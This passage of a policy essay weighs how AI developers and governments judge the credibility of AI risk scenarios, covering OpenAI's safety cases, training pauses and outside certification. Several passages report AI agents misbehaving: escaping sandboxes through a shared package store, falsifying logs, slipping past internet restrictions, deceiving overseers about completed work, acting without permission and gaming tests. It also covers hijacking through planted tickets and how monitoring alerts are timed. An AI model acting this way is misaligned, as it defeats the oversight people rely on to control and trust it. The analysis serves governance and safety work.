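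In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document explaining how it meets both sets of requirements. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The lost order history is far below that level. OpenAI identifies the scenarios itself, with advice from outside experts and governments, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

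Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Two California bills addressed the supply of assessors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

Company policies are easier to change than laws. Anthropic is now on version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it manages the risks of its most capable models. The policy constrains Anthropic only until Anthropic revises it, and the same is true of OpenAI and its frameworks.

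U.S. federal policy is mostly voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, cut from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

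- internal controls on their models, including controls to ensure that models don't hack systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and ensures that the company fixes problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor, so each company can choose its own, and it sets no single testing method. However, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump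 and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### How much proof a scenario needs

Whoever makes the decision also needs a standard of proof. Under the strictest standard, a scenario is credible only if it has occurred in an incident or a realistic test. A looser standard, plausibility, requires evidence for each step but not for the whole chain. Under the loosest, a scenario is credible unless the evidence rules it out, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss it.

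OpenAI applied the loosest standard to GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it determined that the model might have reached Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity capability. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports OpenAI's position that it could not rule this out. According to the governance framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The finding had immediate consequences because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

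This finding concerned a capability, not a complete scenario, so it corresponds to the Air Force's criterion of technical feasibility. OpenAI also had what it called preliminary evidence. Without a requirement for some evidence, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost anything.

OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may reveal more capability. A low score therefore can't rule out a capability by itself, and someone still has to judge how large a safety margin to allow.

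The demonstrated standard has the opposite weakness, because it can exclude real hazards that no one has demonstrated yet. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got an exploit that worked about half the time. An assessor who stopped after the first analysis would have dismissed a real route into users' accounts.

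### Three standards, three scenarios

The choice of standard changes what the database company does about its three routes to the lost order history.

| Scenario | Demonstrated | Plausible | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges which data is unused | Credible, because PocketOS lost its data in a similar way | Credible | Credible |
| An outsider hijacks the agent through a ticket | Not credible until a test shows the whole chain | Credible, because agents have obeyed strangers and run destructive commands | Credible |
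| The agent chases a storage target and disables the alarm | Not credible | Disputed, because agents have broken rules to pass tests, but mostly in tests of hacking | Credible |

If the company requires a demonstration, it will spend on better data labels and separate backups and do nothing about tickets. If it accepts any scenario it can't rule out, all three count as credible, but the standard doesn't help it choose between them.

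The right standard depends on the cost of being wrong. If a safeguard costs C a year and would completely prevent a loss of L, it is worth buying when the yearly probability p satisfies

pL > C, or p > C / L

For a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year and the invented losses from the first section, the break-even probability is 1% for the $1 million mistake, 0.2% for the $5 million hijacking and 0.05% for the $20 million deletion. The company should therefore act on weaker evidence when the loss is larger or the safeguard is cheaper. Requiring a person to approve every deletion costs little and works against all three scenarios, so the company can adopt that rule without settling which standard is right. The standard matters much more for an expensive response, such as stopping a training run.

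Testing can rarely rule out a scenario at such low probabilities. For an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a year, a yearly probability of 0.05% works out to about one event in 20 million tasks. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 60 million clean runs to rule out a higher rate. Changing the design is much faster. An agent with no credential that can delete data, directly or through the release pipeline, can't carry out any of the three scenarios as described.

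### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases usually concern the decision to deploy a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), but OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training.

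The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalize models that exploit their test environments
- measure how often models recognize tests, and set levels of recognition that would block a run
- hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it
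- attack their own sandboxes, and every service the model could reach, to find gaps
- store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them

The last two items respond directly to July's events, when agents escaped through a shared package store and some falsified their logs.

The proposal would also change who decides, by having several senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case and giving each of them a veto over the run. Those responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

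Giving several people a veto is better than requiring a majority, because one well-founded objection is enough. But all of them work for OpenAI and would probably read the same safety case, so they could all overlook whatever it omits. The guidelines include dissents written as pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. These could work much like a second team listing scenarios, if the dissenters write them before reading the main argument.

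thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. For hazard analysis this is a useful rule, because a record of attempts is exactly what a near miss fails to supply.

The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18, the company was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a board committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or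 reject, so the company building the model still makes the final decision.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

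OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop for a scenario it merely couldn't rule out. OpenAI paused again in September, but this too followed an actual incident, in which an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results met the demonstrated standard for the behavior, although no outside loss had occurred. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

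OpenAI made a more lasting change to how it responds to alerts. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. June's message-board alert was genuine, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the monitors had classed it as a critical violation.

The rule suits long attacks like the one in July better than sudden ones. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, so an agent could have up to an hour before anyone stops it. The database agent needs far less time than that to delete data.

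OpenAI says pausing hurt it competitively and that it can't tell whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It decided for itself when it had enough evidence to resume. State officials have tried to gain some control over such decisions through the courts. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, and California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

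### Arguments for and against outside certification

The main argument for an outside judge is that a developer loses time and money whenever it finds a scenario credible. Internal critics can counter that incentive, but OpenAI has moved some safety work into the teams that build its models, and several senior safety staff left in 2026. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and argued that laboratories should operate more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him writing that "the time for trial and error is over". A shared certifier would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI describes, because every developer would face the same delay.

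One objection to outside review is that too few people are qualified to do it. Much of it depends on one small nonprofit, METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated the Hugging Face attack and taken on an embedded assessment at OpenAI. Demand for auditors could attract more people, but training them takes time, and developers compete for the same experts. A certifier could begin with questions that ordinary security auditors can answer, such as whether an agent's credentials match its task.

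Outside assessors also depend on the developer for access. A legal right to documents and interviews would help more than better voluntary terms, because a company couldn't demand a narrower scope in exchange for access. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The Air Force handles a similar problem by placing permanent restrictions on people who read its studies, but it would be hard to recruit AI assessors if they could never again work for a developer.

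The lack of an agreed method may be the strongest objection, because two certifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Carlucci and colleagues note that no risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists. OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A body run by developers would have to show that it isn't writing easy standards for its founders.

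By the start of December, OpenAI had also proposed common limits on capability, under which each company would prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed a limit. It suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as part of the measure. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Even without a perfect measure, a certifier could publish its criteria and have two teams assess the same case, so that readers could see how much the result depends on who assesses it.

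Certification also takes time. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before July 21 and published their summary on October 22, by which time OpenAI had expanded the system. If every model had to wait three months, certifiers would delay useful safety improvements along with risky releases. A certifier could approve a set of permissions and safeguards once, and review a new model only where its abilities undermine the reasoning behind that approval. OpenAI's alert rule is a useful precedent for urgent cases because it stops the activity before people argue about it.

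The remaining worry is false assurance. A customer might read "independently assessed" as "safe" when the assessor looked at only one training run. Any certificate can be misread this way, but the scope of an AI assessment is harder to see. A certificate would be less misleading if it had an expiry date and listed the scenarios, ground rules and model versions it covers. It would also need to state whether anyone has verified the developer's fixes.

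### An agency for each type of threat

None of the AI arrangements described here gives an agency the final word on whether a type of scenario is credible. The closest American equivalent is CAISI, which has tested OpenAI's models for cybersecurity, chemical, biological and other national security risks. The June executive order gives tasks to several federal agencies, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but model review is voluntary. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027.

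Some threats would be easier to assign to a government agency than others. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government agency is the only realistic judge of that threat. Agent hijacking would fit an agency that already handles cybersecurity. No agency is an obvious fit for agents that pursue their own goals, and OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

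Responsibility is also harder to assign for an agent than for a missile, which has one owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that responsibility for an agent is spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure an agent's safety alone. In the database company's case, for example, the model's developer can make hijacking less likely, the cloud provider can separate the backups, and only the company can change the agent's credentials.

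The company could still assign these decisions itself. The accountants and other data owners could judge whether a mistaken deletion is credible, since they know which records look unused but aren't. The security team could judge whether the planted ticket is credible. For an agent with its own goals, the company could ask an outside specialist, provided the engineer who installed the agent doesn't choose the specialist or limit what the specialist may see.
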